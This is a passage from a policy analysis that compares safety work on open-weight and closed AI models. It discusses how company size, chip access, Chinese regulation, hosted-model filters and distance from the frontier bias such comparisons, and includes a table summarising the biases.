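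These results compare DeepSeek with itself over time, which removes most differences between companies. They show that a developer can improve an open model's behaviour from one version to the next, as Meta did with its closed model Muse Spark between versions 1.0 and 1.1. They do not show that DeepSeek spent more on safety. A model that follows instructions better will score better on several of these tests, and DeepSeek would want that improvement for commercial reasons anyway. Fangcun's results also don't show whether DeepSeek would have done more for a closed model, because there was no closed DeepSeek model to compare.

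### How differences between companies bias the answer

An open Chinese model and a closed American one differ in much more than whether anyone can download them. Company size is the easiest difference to quantify. CAISI puts Z.AI's 2025 revenue at $105 million, while Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If both companies spent a hypothetical 2% of revenue on model safety, Z.AI would spend $2.1 million in a year and Anthropic $326 million in six months. Anthropic's larger budget would probably give it better tests and more dependable refusals, for reasons unrelated to openness.

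Publishing a model's weights may reduce its developer's revenue, since other companies can then sell access to the model. Adjusting for revenue could therefore hide some or all of the effect of openness on safety spending. But Z.AI would still be much smaller than Anthropic if it closed its models, so most of the difference in size probably has other causes.

A developer's country affects its safety spending partly through access to computing power. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on advanced chips leave Chinese developers fewer resources for testing (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). They may want the limits lifted, but their argument is plausible because dangerous-capability tests use the same scarce chips as training. The Asia Society also found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than a research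 priority of their own.

China's AI rules could bias a comparison in either direction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), China requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, which makes them more accountable than Western companies on some measures. Its binding rules mainly govern public applications and their effects on users, with a focus on political content and social stability, so a Chinese company may spend a good deal on safety work that a test of hacking or biology would miss. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*, the Chinese government could also stop companies from publishing weights. Its decision to allow the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggests that it did not consider the risk unacceptable, and developers that expect the government to allow their releases have less reason to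 prepare for an objection.

Open developers' best excuse for testing their models less is that those models trail the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If those closed models proved safe enough, a developer might reasonably test an open one less. But the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and the excuse weakens as the gap shrinks. It was fairly good for V3.2 but is weak for GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar overall to GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months after it had launched GPT-5 with the safeguards it requires at High.

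Z.AI's next release suggests that a model's ability can affect how cautiously a developer releases it, even when the developer stays open. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.AI let only selected security partners use the model at first, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. The company, its country and its policy of openness were the same as in June, but the model was better at hacking and the Hugging Face attack had made people more nervous about that. Either change could explain the extra care.

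Grades for whole companies have the same problems. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave every Chinese company it assessed a grade in the D range, and DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba had no public safety framework at the time, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, came first, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both publish open-weight models, finished just behind it. The grades also measure something different from how models behave in tests. In July 2026 the institute called Z.AI more transparent than its Chinese peers, but that summer SaferAI found that Z.AI's model refused nothing.

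The table lists the main differences, which way each would skew a comparison between open Chinese models and closed American ones, and whether comparing two models from the same company solves the problem.

| Difference | Likely effect on the comparison | Does a within-developer comparison remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and revenue | Makes openness look worse, because smaller companies can afford less | Yes |
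| Country and access to chips | Makes openness look worse | Yes |
| Law | Unclear, since Chinese rules require work that hacking and biology tests miss | Mostly, though some laws treat open and closed models differently |
| Publishing habits | Makes openness look worse if the open developers are more secretive | Mostly, though a company may write more about its main product |
| Filters on a hosted model | Makes openness look worse when a tester compares bare weights with a filtered service | No |
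| Distance from the frontier | Makes openness look worse, because weaker models need fewer tests | No |

Most of these differences make open developers look less careful for reasons other than openness. A raw gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic therefore probably overstates the effect of releasing weights, perhaps greatly, but nobody has measured how much each difference contributes.

The filter problem applies to the SaferAI and Fangcun tests, which used the developers' own APIs. CAISI rented chips and ran DeepSeek V4 on them, so its results show what a person with the weights would get.

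### The weaker model is usually the open one

Comparing models from the same company doesn't remove differences in ability, because developers that make both open-weight and closed models usually open the weaker one. OpenAI's gpt-oss was weaker than GPT-5, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, the open-weight release of Muse Spark 1.2, was weaker than the closed Muse Wonder. If a flagship comes close to a danger threshold in three areas and an open model does so in only one, the flagship would get three times as much demanding testing even if the company ignored openness when deciding what to test.

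One way around this is to compare the open model with an older closed model of the same ability. OpenAI's o4-mini is a natural choice for gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues chose it as a closed model of similar general ability. But this comparison has the opposite bias, because the newer open model benefits from tests and training methods that did not exist when the older one launched.

It would help to compare an open model with both the current flagship and an older closed model of equal ability. If the open model received more pre-release work than the flagship despite being weaker, that would be good evidence that its developer was responding to openness. Less work than the older model received, despite the better methods now available, would be good evidence of neglect. Anything in between could result from ability and timing alone.

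Neither comparison works for companies that have always released the weights of their best models. That could change for DeepSeek if it applies its new policy and withholds the weights of a frontier model while publishing those of another. Outsiders could then compare the two, although the open model would again be the weaker one.
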